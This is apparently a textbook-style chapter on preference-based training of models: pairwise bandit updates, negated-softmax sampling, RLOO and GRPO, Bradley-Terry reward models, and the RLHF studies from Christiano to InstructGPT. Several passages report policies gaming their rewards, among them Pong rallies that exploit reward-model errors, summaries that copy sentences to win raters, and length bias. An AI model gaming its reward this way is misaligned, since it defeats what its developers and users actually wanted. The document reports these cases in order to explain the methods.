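With a learning rate $\gamma$, the update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \gamma\, \Delta(y_i, y_j)\Big[\big(\phi(x, y_i) - \mathbb{E}_{p_w}[\phi]\big) - \big(\phi(x, y_j) - \mathbb{E}_{p_{-w}}[\phi]\big)\Big]$$

It raises the weights of features that $y_i$ has more of than the policy's average output, and lowers the weights of features that $y_j$ has more of than the negated model's average output. The minus sign in front of $y_j$'s features comes from negating the weights. If both outputs share a feature, their contributions cancel and only the averages remain.

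The reward and loss versions have the same average update when there are no ties, but they learn from different pairs. The reward version changes the weights only when the model ordered the pair correctly, while the loss version used in 2016 changes them only when the order was wrong. Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, in *Learning Structured Predictors from Bandit Feedback for Interactive NLP*, note that a win for the output from the negated model is a strong signal for correction.

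### Results for linear models

The main test adapted a French-to-English system from European Parliament proceedings to news commentary. The system encoded the possible translations of a sentence in a compact graph and scored them with about 200,000 features. Its BLEU score was 0.265 before adaptation and 0.283 after tuning on reference translations from the new domain. Learning from pairs reached 0.273 after 115,000 iterations, while learning from scores reached 0.267 after 370,000. Even if each comparison counts as two judgments, the pairwise method used 230,000, about 40% fewer than the score-based method.

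The iteration counts show when each method reached its best result on development data. Sokolov and colleagues also report them for other tasks.

| Task | Scores: result | Scores: iterations | Pairs: result | Pairs: iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification (error, lower is better) | 0.031 | 2.0M | 0.083 | 0.5M |
| Handwriting recognition (error, lower is better) | 0.261 | 14.4M | 0.332 | 9.3M |
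| Finding noun phrases (F1, higher is better) | 0.923 | 7.5M | 0.914 | 4.7M |
| Translation, choosing from 5,000 candidates (BLEU) | 0.269 | 3.8M | 0.275 | 1.2M |
| Translation, searching the whole graph (BLEU) | 0.267 | 370k | 0.273 | 115k |

The pairwise method stopped earlier in all five tests, but it gave better results only for translation. In text classification, its error was more than twice as high. Stopping earlier with a worse result doesn't show faster learning, so only the translation results clearly favour pairs.

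In the test with the whole graph, the best learning rate on development data was ten times larger for pairs than for scores. The larger rate could account for some of the speed, although a method with less noisy updates can also work with larger steps.

### Whether low variance explains the speed

The theory gives pairs no advantage in how the number of iterations grows with the accuracy required. Sokolov and colleagues apply a general result on stochastic gradient methods, which needs the updates to be unbiased and to have limited variance. The number of iterations that brings the expected squared gradient below $\epsilon$ is then of the order

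$$\frac{L}{\epsilon} + \frac{L\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the update. For small $\epsilon$, halving it roughly quadruples the number of iterations, with scores and with pairs alike. Earlier methods for learning from comparisons did without gradients, and their bound also grows with the number of weights, which would be a serious handicap with 200,000 features.

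Any difference in speed between training on scores and training on pairs must then come from $L$ and $\sigma^2$. Sokolov and colleagues estimated both quantities for the translation system, using the same learning rate for every method.

| Feedback | $L$ | $\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1.63 | $3.13 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Pairs, binary label | 0.08 | $3.79 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Pairs, clipped difference | 0.10 | $1.78 \times 10^{-7}$ |

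They suggest that low variance may explain the fast convergence. The measurements are consistent with the direction of this effect but greatly overpredict its size. The product $L\sigma^2$ is about 170 times smaller for binary pairs than for scores, while the number of iterations fell by a factor of about three.

The variance also depends on the size of the labels. Multiplying every label by 0.1 divides the variance by 100 without making the updates more informative. The variance is about 213 times lower with difference labels than with binary ones, as one would expect if the typical difference in sentence-level BLEU were about 0.07. Yet binary labels gave better translations. The 2016 version also ignores every pair that the model already ranks correctly, so many of its updates may have been zero, which would lower the variance too.

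Low variance may have helped the pairwise method in translation, but it can't be the whole explanation. In finding noun phrases, the method worked best with difference labels, which had a higher variance than scores (0.03 compared with 0.01), yet it still needed fewer iterations.

### Why negation fails for whole neural outputs

A neural sequence model doesn't score complete outputs against each other. At each step it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits $o_v$ into probabilities. Kreutzer and colleagues negate the logits inside the softmax to get a second distribution:

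$$p^+(k) = \frac{e^{o_k}}{\sum_v e^{o_v}} \qquad\qquad p^-(k) = \frac{e^{-o_k}}{\sum_v e^{-o_v}}$$

With three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, $p^+$ is (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) and $p^-$ is (0.090, 0.245, 0.665). These are the same numbers as for the three candidate translations, but here $p^-$ reverses the ranking of possible next tokens, not of whole outputs.

A real vocabulary makes the problem worse. Suppose 100 of 30,000 words are plausible at some point in a sentence and have logits of 8, while the rest have logits of 0. The policy samples a plausible word 91% of the time. The negated softmax samples one about once in 900,000 draws and otherwise samples uniformly from the 29,900 implausible words. An output sampled entirely this way is a string of unrelated words. The linear system avoided this because even its lowest-ranked candidates were translations of the source sentence.

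Kreutzer and colleagues therefore draw only one token of $y_j$ from the negated softmax. The sampling algorithm works as follows.

1. Choose one position in the output at random.
2. At each position, find the most probable next token. Together these tokens form the greedy output.
3. Sample the next token of $y_i$ from $p^+$.
4. Sample the next token of $y_j$ from $p^+$ too, except at the chosen position, where it comes from $p^-$.
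5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until both outputs are complete, then obtain the preference label and update the weights.

This keeps $y_j$ fairly fluent and related to the source. However, the algorithm computes $p^+$ and $p^-$ at each position from the greedy output so far, not from the tokens it has sampled. If the greedy output begins "The contract expires" and the algorithm samples "agreements" as the second word of $y_i$, it still chooses the third word as if it followed "The contract", which could produce "The agreements expires".

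Kreutzer's thesis defines a pair's probability as the product of its two outputs' probabilities, as in the linear case, but acknowledges that the result is "no longer a proper probability distribution". This weakens the convergence analysis, which requires each update to be an unbiased estimate of the objective's gradient. The thesis extends the analysis to the neural method but lists the approximate pair distribution as a drawback.

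### What the update does at each position

The neural update moves the weights in the direction

$$\Delta(y_i, y_j)\,\big(\nabla \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x) + \nabla \log p_\theta(y_j \mid x)\big)$$

Like the linear model's update, the neural update adds two gradients. In the linear model, negating all the weights made the gradient for $y_j$ point away from its features. The neural version applies the negation to only one token of $y_j$, so the update makes every other token of $y_j$ more probable, along with the tokens of $y_i$.

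Take the three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 again. If the algorithm samples the third token from $p^-$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to logit $k$ is $p^-(k)$, minus 1 for the sampled token:

$$(0.090,\; 0.245,\; 0.665 - 1) = (0.090,\; 0.245,\; -0.335)$$

The update lowers the logit of the sampled token and raises the other two. If the algorithm had sampled the same token from $p^+$, the gradient would have been (−0.665, −0.245, +0.910), which raises that token's logit.

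Suppose $y_i$ has the first token at this position. Its gradient is (0.335, −0.245, −0.090), and the sum of the two gradients is (0.425, 0, −0.425). The sum pushes $y_i$'s token up and $y_j$'s token down, as a preference should.

At any other position, both tokens come from $p^+$. Suppose $y_i$ has the first token, $y_j$ has the second, and the judge prefers $y_i$. The sum is then

$$(0.335,\; -0.245,\; -0.090) + (-0.665,\; 0.755,\; -0.090) = (-0.330,\; 0.510,\; -0.180)$$

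The update lowers the logit of the preferred output's token and raises that of the rejected output's token, because the preferred token was already likely. Sampling the preferred token therefore raises its logit less than sampling the rejected token lowers that same logit.

One such update could be noise that averages out. To find the average update, suppose that an output's reward is the sum of its tokens' contributions, that the first token contributes 1 at each position and the others 0, and that the label is the plain difference in reward. The average updates to the three logits are then as follows.

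| Method and position | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, every position | +0.223 | −0.163 | −0.060 |
| Pairs, position with the negated softmax | +0.305 | −0.185 | −0.120 |
| Pairs, all other positions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the other positions, a good token in $y_i$ increases the label and a good token in $y_j$ decreases it. The update adds both gradients, so the effects cancel. In an output of 20 tokens, a score would on average push all 20 positions in the right direction, while a comparison would push only one. Real rewards such as gGLEU depend on sequences of words, so the cancellation would be only approximate.

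The policy may not learn much from the one useful position either. With a vocabulary of 30,000, the token sampled from the negated softmax is usually a word that the policy would almost never produce, and making it even less likely hardly changes the policy's outputs. That token may also decide the comparison by itself, so that the label provides little information about the rest of the output.

Neither Kreutzer's thesis nor the paper by Kreutzer and colleagues makes this calculation, and no experiment isolates the effect, so its link to the weak neural results is an inference. The thesis does reach a compatible conclusion, that splitting an output into tokens "prohibits a simple transfer of the pairwise objective" to neural translation.

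### Adapting a neural translation model

Kreutzer and colleagues tested the method in the French-to-English news experiment described earlier and also adapted the model to TED talks. The table shows the gain in BLEU over the starting model and the number of iterations needed to reach the best result on validation data. The word-based models replace unknown words after translation, and the subword models build them from smaller pieces.

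| Feedback and model | News: gain | News: iterations | TED: gain | TED: iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, binary label, words | 1.40 | 22k | 0.26 | 14k |
| Pairs, binary label, subwords | 1.72 | 14k | 0.20 | 69k |
| Pairs, difference label, words | 1.43 | 12k | 0.26 | 9k |
| Pairs, difference label, subwords | 1.79 | 8k | 0.24 | 55k |
| Scores, words | 2.45 | 349k | 5.18 | 1.1M |
| Scores, subwords | 2.89 | 543k | 4.18 | 831k |
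| Scores with a baseline, words | 3.47 | 531k | 5.85 | 644k |
| Scores with a baseline, subwords | 4.08 | 755k | 5.89 | 742k |

Score-based training without a baseline is the fairer comparison, because the pairwise method had no baseline either. Score-based training still gained about 1 BLEU point more than pairwise training on news and 4 to 5 points more on TED talks, where the pairwise gains were not significant. The type of label used for the pairs made almost no difference, so missing information about the size of the quality gap within a pair does not explain why the pairwise method did worse.

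Kreutzer and colleagues describe the low iteration counts as a speedup of one to two orders of magnitude. This has some practical value on news, where a project with human raters could collect the 8,000 comparisons that produced a gain of 1.79 points, but not 755,000 scores. The news data has 40,000 sentences, so the pairwise method stopped before seeing each sentence once, while the best score-based model went through them about 19 times.

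On TED talks, the counts are more likely low because training had stopped helping. The learning rate that worked best on validation data was $10^{-5}$ for scores, $10^{-6}$ for pairs on news and $10^{-7}$ for pairs on TED. The Adam optimizer usually changes a weight by at most about the learning rate per step. With 20 sentences per step, the longest pairwise run on TED could change a weight by roughly 0.0003 in total, about a thousand times less than the best score-based run could.

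Such small changes also explain why the pairwise models forgot so little. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler compare how much each subword model lost on its original domain in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Seq2Seq Learning*. After adaptation to TED talks, the pairwise model lost 0.02 BLEU points on parliamentary text, compared with 1.97 for the model trained on scores with a baseline and 8.42 for the model trained on reference translations. After adaptation to news, where the pairwise model did learn something, it lost 0.90 points, compared with 1.93 for the model trained on scores with a baseline.

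### The antithetic-variate reading

Kreutzer and colleagues attribute the speedup to variance reduction by antithetic variates. This technique estimates an average from pairs of samples with opposite errors. For example, to estimate the mean of a random number between 0 and 1, one can draw $u$ and average it with $1 - u$. The result is always exactly 0.5. In general,

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{X_1 + X_2}{2}\right) = \frac{1}{4}\big(\mathrm{Var}(X_1) + \mathrm{Var}(X_2) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_1, X_2)\big)$$

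so a negative covariance makes the average less noisy than with independent samples. In this reading, $X_1$ is the gradient for $y_i$ and $X_2$ is the gradient for $y_j$. Kreutzer and colleagues say that it holds "under certain assumptions", with the opposite rankings of $p^+$ and $p^-$ providing the negative dependence.

The sampling algorithm does not seem to meet those assumptions. *Differentiable Antithetic Sampling for Variance Reduction in Stochastic Variational Inference* (2018) explains that the estimate stays unbiased if the second sample, taken on its own, has the same distribution as the first. This is true of $u$ and $1 - u$, but not of a token from $p^+$ and a token from $p^-$.

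Opposite distributions also don't create a negative covariance by themselves. The algorithm draws the two tokens independently, so their gradients have zero covariance before the label is taken into account. The samples would need to share some randomness, as $u$ and $1 - u$ do. *Adaptive Correlated Monte Carlo for Contextual Categorical Sequence Generation* (2019) does this for sequence models by computing several sampled tokens from the same random numbers. Antithetic sampling is therefore a weak explanation for the low iteration counts. The measured variances don't support it either, since they come from the linear models, which also draw the two outputs independently.

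### Subtracting one gradient from the other

Later methods sample both outputs from the policy and subtract their gradients, as losses for stored pairs also do. A simple example is RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), in which the baseline for each output is the average reward of the others sampled for the same prompt. With two outputs, the general formula in *Back to Basics* (2024) reduces to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big)$$

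Each output's reward serves as the other's baseline, which keeps the estimate unbiased, as Lambert explains. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) also derives an update that depends on the difference between two rewards, by swapping the two outputs and averaging.

In the example where $y_i$ had the first token and $y_j$ the second, subtracting the gradients gives (1, −1, 0) instead of (−0.330, 0.510, −0.180). The update now raises the preferred token's logit, lowers the rejected token's, and leaves the third unchanged. If both outputs have the same token after the same beginning, the gradients cancel, so the update concentrates on the places where the outputs differ. This method needs no negated softmax, and both outputs are ordinary samples from the policy.

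The formula also works without scores. If we replace the reward difference with +1 when the judge prefers $y_1$ and −1 when the judge prefers $y_2$, the average update increases the policy's chance of beating a frozen copy of itself. The objective is not stuck at 0.5, because the copy does not improve along with the policy.

Reasoning models are often trained on similar contrasts, because many of their answers are simply right or wrong. GRPO compares a group of answers to the same question. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that when rewards only mark answers as right or wrong, the GRPO objective without its drift penalty contrasts the right answers with the wrong ones. It raises the average probability of the right answers and lowers that of the wrong ones, both relative to the policy that generated them. A group whose answers are all right or all wrong produces no update because it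 has no contrast.

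## Fitting a reward model to comparisons and training against it

Updating the policy on each preference as it arrives uses each judgment only once, and a policy may need millions of outputs to learn from. The two-stage method instead fits a reward model to the preferences and trains the policy on the reward model's scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used this method to make a language model continue stories in a cheerful style. People made about 5,000 judgments. A reward model learned to predict their choices, then scored the 2 million outputs that the policy sampled during training.

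### Turning the Bradley–Terry formula into a loss

The reward model is usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number for the whole text instead of one number per vocabulary token. Call this number $r_\phi(x, y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the weights. If it plays the part of the hidden quality in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the judgments are independent, the probability of all $N$ judgments in the data set is

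$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i, y_{c,i}) - r_\phi(x_i, y_{r,i})\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen output and $y_r$ the rejected one. Training looks for the weights that make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns a quantity to maximize into a loss to minimize:

$$L(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i, y_{c,i}) - r_\phi(x_i, y_{r,i})\big)$$

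For a single pair, let $\Delta$ be the reward of the chosen output minus the reward of the rejected one. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ with respect to $\Delta$ is $-(1 - \sigma(\Delta))$, the negative of the probability the model assigns to the rejected output being preferred. The table shows one pair that the model ranks correctly and one that it ranks wrongly.

| Chosen reward | Rejected reward | $\Delta$ | Loss | Gradient, chosen | Gradient, rejected |
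|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.313 | −0.269 | +0.269 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 1.313 | −0.731 | +0.731 |

Training moves each reward against its gradient. If we could change the rewards directly, with a step size of 0.5, the first pair would move from 1.5 and 0.5 to 1.63 and 0.37. The second would move from 0.5 and 1.5 to 0.87 and 1.13, which closes most of the gap. In a real network, the same weights produce all the rewards, so a step on one pair also changes the rewards of similar outputs.

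### Where to put zero

The two gradients in each row of the table add up to zero, so no comparison pushes both rewards up or both down. Adding the same constant to every reward also leaves the loss unchanged, so the zero point has to be chosen separately. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled the rewards so that outputs from the starting model had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set the average reward of human-written summaries to 0, so a positive reward means that the model rates a summary as better than the average human-written one.

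The scale and zero point of the learned reward matter when training combines it with a number from another source. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation that had no full stop where they wanted one. Because they had normalized the learned reward, −1 was one standard deviation below the starting model's average. Without normalization, it could have been the highest reward available.

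Each prompt's rewards include a separate unknown constant, and shifting all rewards by the same amount can't remove these constants. A reward of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another is therefore weak evidence that the first output is better.

### From simulated robots to chat models

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the two-stage method to deep neural networks, though not yet to text. Contractors watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. The reward model scored each moment, and the sum of the scores over a clip replaced $r(x,y)$ in the loss. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. A one-legged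 robot also learned to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, from about 900 comparisons that one of the researchers made in less than an hour.

Most of the tasks had a true reward, so Christiano and colleagues measured success by that reward rather than by how often people preferred the result. They also found a problem that later projects had to work around. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward model was trained only on early behaviour, and the policy exploited its errors on later behaviour. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

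Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability to $0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05$. This is useful for noisy data because it limits the loss on any pair to $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3. Without this change, a wrongly labelled pair with $\Delta = -10$ would have a loss of about 10.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 language model. Raters picked the best of four outputs, and the reward model's loss was the negative logarithm of that output's Plackett–Luce probability, though the printed formula omits the minus sign. After about 5,000 such choices, people preferred the trained model's story continuations to the starting model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for vivid description. Using 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement.

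Summaries were harder. With 60,000 judgments, the policy's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written ones 96% of the time, but this result is suspect because the policy had learned to copy. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Raters slightly preferred the output of an even simpler method that just copied the first three sentences. Copying is an easy way to stay accurate, and the instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. Some raters may also have used copying as a quick check of a summary's quality. The researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices between Reddit summaries but with the raters on only 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

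Stiennon and colleagues worked on improving their raters' judgments before training the model. They collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, trained the raters, answered their questions in a chat room and kept measuring agreement, which reached 77% between raters and researchers. The data set had 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries. People preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. The 61% is far below 96% but is much better evidence, because these raters were judging what the researchers wanted judged. Part of the gain came from length, since correcting for it lowered the preference rate of the larger policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, by about 5 points to 65%.

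In the same study, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy on new pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. The reward model was also biased toward longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

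*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) moved from one task to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. About 40 contractors supplied the training data for the resulting models, called InstructGPT, including rankings of outputs for 33,000 prompts. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, a model of the same size without this training, 85% of the time. They preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, which is a fairer comparison because GPT-3 had never learned to follow instructions.

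The rankings came from a small group of raters, but reward models trained on some of the raters predicted the others' preferences almost as accurately. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four fifths of the raters, and the models predicted those raters' preferences with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining raters' with 69.6%.

### Keeping the pairs from one ranking together

InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, and each output appears in eight of them. Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling all such pairs into one data set made the reward model overfit in a single pass, because the same output was used in up to eight separate updates.

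They solved this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into a single update and averaging the losses. This also saves computation, because the network reads each of the nine outputs once instead of reading two outputs for each of 36 pairs. According to Lambert, this kind of grouping is now typical.

The combined update has a simple form. For a ranking of $K$ outputs, the gradient on the reward of output $i$ is

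$$\frac{\text{predicted wins of } i \;-\; \text{actual wins of } i}{K(K-1)/2}, \qquad \text{predicted wins of } i = \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Suppose a rater ranks A above B above C while the model gives all three a reward of 0. The model predicts one win for each, but the actual wins are 2, 1 and 0, so the gradients of the loss with respect to the rewards are −1/3, 0 and +1/3. A gradient descent step raises A's reward, lowers C's and leaves B's unchanged.

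Averaging over pairs still treats them as independent, unlike the Plackett–Luce formula, but this may matter little in practice. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on rankings of three to five items, either split into pairs or treated whole. On two tasks, the final success rates did not differ significantly. On the third, whole rankings did better with five items, but the test was not corrected for multiple comparisons. With only five training runs per setting, small differences would have gone undetected.

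### Training the policy against the reward

The second stage needs prompts but no labels. InstructGPT used 31,000 of them.

1. Sample outputs from the current policy for a batch of prompts.
2. Score each complete output with the reward model.
3. Subtract the penalty for drifting from the reference model.
4. Subtract a baseline. The result, called the advantage $A$, is positive for outputs that did better than expected.
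5. Raise the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lower that of the others, using the policy gradient.
6. Sample new outputs from the updated policy and repeat.

All four studies compute the gradient with established reinforcement learning algorithms, and the three on language use proximal policy optimization (PPO). Sampling is expensive, so PPO takes several steps on the same batch. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, went through each batch four times. By the later steps, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the outputs. PPO therefore limits how much it can gain from any one token. If $\rho$ is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability when sampled, the quantity to maximize is

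$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1 - \varepsilon,\, 1 + \varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

where the clip function keeps $\rho$ within the stated range. Take $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token that the policy sampled with a probability of 0.10. If the advantage is positive, raising the probability to 0.12 increases the objective, but going further brings nothing more. If the advantage is negative, the incentive to lower the probability ends at 0.08.

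The penalty weight $\beta$ can be fixed or adjusted during training. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ could end up at different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target distance and raised $\beta$ by up to 2% per update when the policy was farther away than the target, or lowered it by up to 2% when the policy was closer.

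Even with the penalty, InstructGPT lost accuracy on some public tests, including French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of that accuracy by mixing in ordinary next-token training on pretraining text. The second stage also takes a lot of compute, about 320 GPU-days for Stiennon and colleagues' larger policy.

### Scores within a group

GRPO takes its baseline from a group of outputs for the same prompt, and also divides by the spread of their rewards. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of output $i$ is

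$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Four outputs with rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.61, so their advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Every token in an output gets that output's advantage, and the update uses the same clipping as PPO.

Subtracting the group's mean suits a reward model trained on comparisons, because it removes the unknown constant for each prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation is more questionable. Rewards of 1.02, 1.00, 0.99 and 0.99 give the same advantages as the rewards above, although differences that small may be only error in the reward model. GRPO also usually adds the drift penalty separately, after standardizing, so doubling all the rewards has no effect, whereas without the division it would have the effect of halving $\beta$.

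### Added margins

Some developers change the first-stage loss by subtracting a margin $m$ inside the logistic function:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

The chosen output then has to score more than $m$ above the rejected one before the loss falls below 0.69. If raters recorded how strongly they preferred an output, $m$ can be larger for strong preferences. Another option is to multiply the loss by the preference strength, as in the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, which gives strong pairs more weight without changing the target for any pair.

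With a margin in the loss, the gap between two rewards generally no longer matches the log-odds of the preference. Suppose raters prefer A to B 73.1% of the time. The basic loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by 1, the log-odds of that preference. With a margin of 1 on every judgment, including those that favor B, the loss is lowest when the gap is about 1.65. The ranking is the same, but the wider gaps act like a smaller $\beta$ in the second stage. A team that adds margins without retuning $\beta$ can't tell whether a change in the policy came from better rewards or from wider gaps.

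### Classifying outputs one at a time

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, question whether the loss has to follow the Bradley–Terry formula at all. A reward model used to pick the best output has to rank outputs correctly, but it doesn't have to predict how often people will prefer one to another. They suggest splitting each pair and training an ordinary classifier to predict whether an output won its comparison. The classifier's log-odds $s$ then serve as the reward, and the loss for a pair is

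$$L = -\log \sigma\big(s(x, y_c)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-s(x, y_r)\big)$$

For log-odds of 1.5 and 0.5 the loss is 1.18, and it falls to 0.95 if both drop by 1. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this one sets its zero point at an even chance of winning. But that chance depends on the opponents, so a mediocre answer to a question that the policy usually gets wrong will win as often as a good answer to an easy one.

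Sun and colleagues compared the two losses in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two sets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. They took the preferences from an existing reward model and added simulated errors. They then used each new reward model to pick the best of 500 outputs, and scored the picks with the existing reward model. Classifiers generally did better, and their scores fell less as the error rate rose from 5% to 38%, but the Bradley–Terry loss did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

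Real preference data usually contains more than 10% disagreement, which favours the classifier. But these reward models were small networks or decision trees trained on fixed text embeddings, not fine-tuned language models, and Sun and colleagues did not train a policy with them. Picking the best output depends only on how the reward model ranks the outputs, while reinforcement learning under a drift penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between their scores. The Bradley–Terry loss might therefore have an advantage in reinforcement learning that this test could not detect.

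### Comparing answers to different prompts

Neither loss requires both outputs to answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues argue that mixing prompts makes the labels more accurate, because the typical gap in quality is larger and larger gaps are easier to judge. If quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 among the outputs for one prompt, two of them differ by 1.13 on average. If the average quality also varies between prompts, also with a standard deviation of 1, two outputs for different prompts differ by 1.60 on average. In one of their examples, simulated raters label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly, and doubling the spread of quality raises this to 77.8%.

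In experiments with 40,000 comparisons, reward models trained on pairs with mixed prompts picked better outputs than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The benefit was largest when the two outputs in each same-prompt pair were similar in quality. It mostly disappeared when each same-prompt pair consisted of the best and worst of ten outputs, but choosing those outputs already requires a reward model. Same-prompt pairs drawn at random were about as close in quality as pairs chosen to be similar, so the disadvantage of training on same-prompt pairs is probably common.

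Using a simulated rater makes comparing responses to different prompts look easier than it is. A reward model can compare a poem with tax advice because it scores every response, but a person may not understand what they are being asked to judge. If the reward model was trained on same-prompt comparisons, the baseline of its scores for each prompt is partly arbitrary, so some of its mixed-prompt labels reflect accidents of training. The experiments show that mixed-prompt comparisons help when the rater has a consistent scale across prompts, but the human studies of scoring give some reason to doubt that people have one.

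### Reward models that write a critique

Generative reward models are language models that read two outputs, write a critique of both and then name the better one. The critique gives reasons for the choice, which a reward model that outputs only a number can't do. Developers train generative reward models by reinforcement learning on the same preference data. The model writes several critiques of each pair, and a critique earns a reward of 1 if its final verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't.

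With only two possible verdicts, a model can often be right for bad reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with human critiques of the same pairs. Even among the strongest models, 20–30% or more of the correct verdicts followed a flawed critique. The figure was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically as a judge. Such mismatches were very rare in mathematics, where a lucky guess is unlikely.

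A critique counted as flawed if it made different points from the human one, even if it identified a real fault that the human critique had missed. The true rates of flawed critiques may therefore be lower. Even so, rewarding every correct verdict equally rewards some bad reasoning.

Wang and colleagues gave the judge a bonus when its verdict was correct and the main points of its critique matched those of the human critique. GPT-5 mini compared the two. On 49 hand-checked examples, it recognized sound critiques with 86% accuracy when given the human critique's main points, but only 49% without them. The bonus made the trained judges more accurate on new pairs. Since few data sets contain human critiques, the researchers also trained another model to predict the bonus for examples without one, and kept updating that model as the judge's writing changed.

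### Rewarding an output for its wins

A pairwise judge names a winner, but the policy gradient needs a number for each output. The simplest conversion is the share of comparisons that an output wins within its group:

$$r_i = \frac{\text{wins of output } i}{G - 1}$$

If, in a group of four outputs, A beats the other three, B beats two, C beats one and D beats none, their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. GRPO turns these into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. With only two outputs, the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, and subtracting the mean gives the pairwise update in the previous section.

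Since the outputs compete only with each other, the average reward in a group is always 0.5. A chart of average reward during training is therefore flat, and developers need a separate test against a fixed opponent to see whether the policy is improving. Rewards are also noisy when the outputs in a group are close in quality. If four outputs are equally good and the judge picks winners at random, the six wins cannot be split evenly among them. GRPO then scales these random differences up to the size of real ones. Letting the judge declare ties reduces this noise.

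Moonshot AI used comparisons within groups of responses to train Kimi K2, released in 2025. For tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing, the model sampled several responses and ranked them by comparing pairs against written criteria. Some criteria described what a good assistant does, and others were meant to stop the policy from exploiting the judge. Moonshot also kept training the model as a judge on tasks with checkable answers, so that its judging would improve along with its responses. The training update subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward but does not divide by the spread, which avoids scaling up small differences.

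Recent work extends the idea. *RRC* (2026) builds rewards for open-ended chat from the rankings of a generative reward model trained on 40,500 human preferences. *Open Rubric System* (2026) prompts its judge to list the differences between two answers first, and then to write general criteria based on those differences, so that the judge does not rely on one fixed checklist.

Comparisons can also distinguish between attempts that a checkable reward scores the same. Two attempts to fix a bug may both pass every test, even if one found the fault methodically and the other by trial and error. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the policy compares its own successful attempts and earns a reward for the better working method. Its judgments agreed moderately with a separate judge, Kimi K2.5, with a macro-F1 of about 0.6 to 0.7. Guessing would give about 0.5 if both answers were equally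 common. Late in training, agreement declined somewhat, though the policy kept improving at its tasks.

### What the comparisons cost

Scoring a group of $G$ outputs takes $G$ calls to a reward model. Comparing every pair takes $G(G-1)/2$ calls to a judge, which must read two outputs each time and may also write a critique. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, lists group sizes from 8 outputs per prompt for instruction following to 128 for tool use. Comparing every pair would take 28 judge calls per prompt for a group of 8 and 8,128 for a group of 128.

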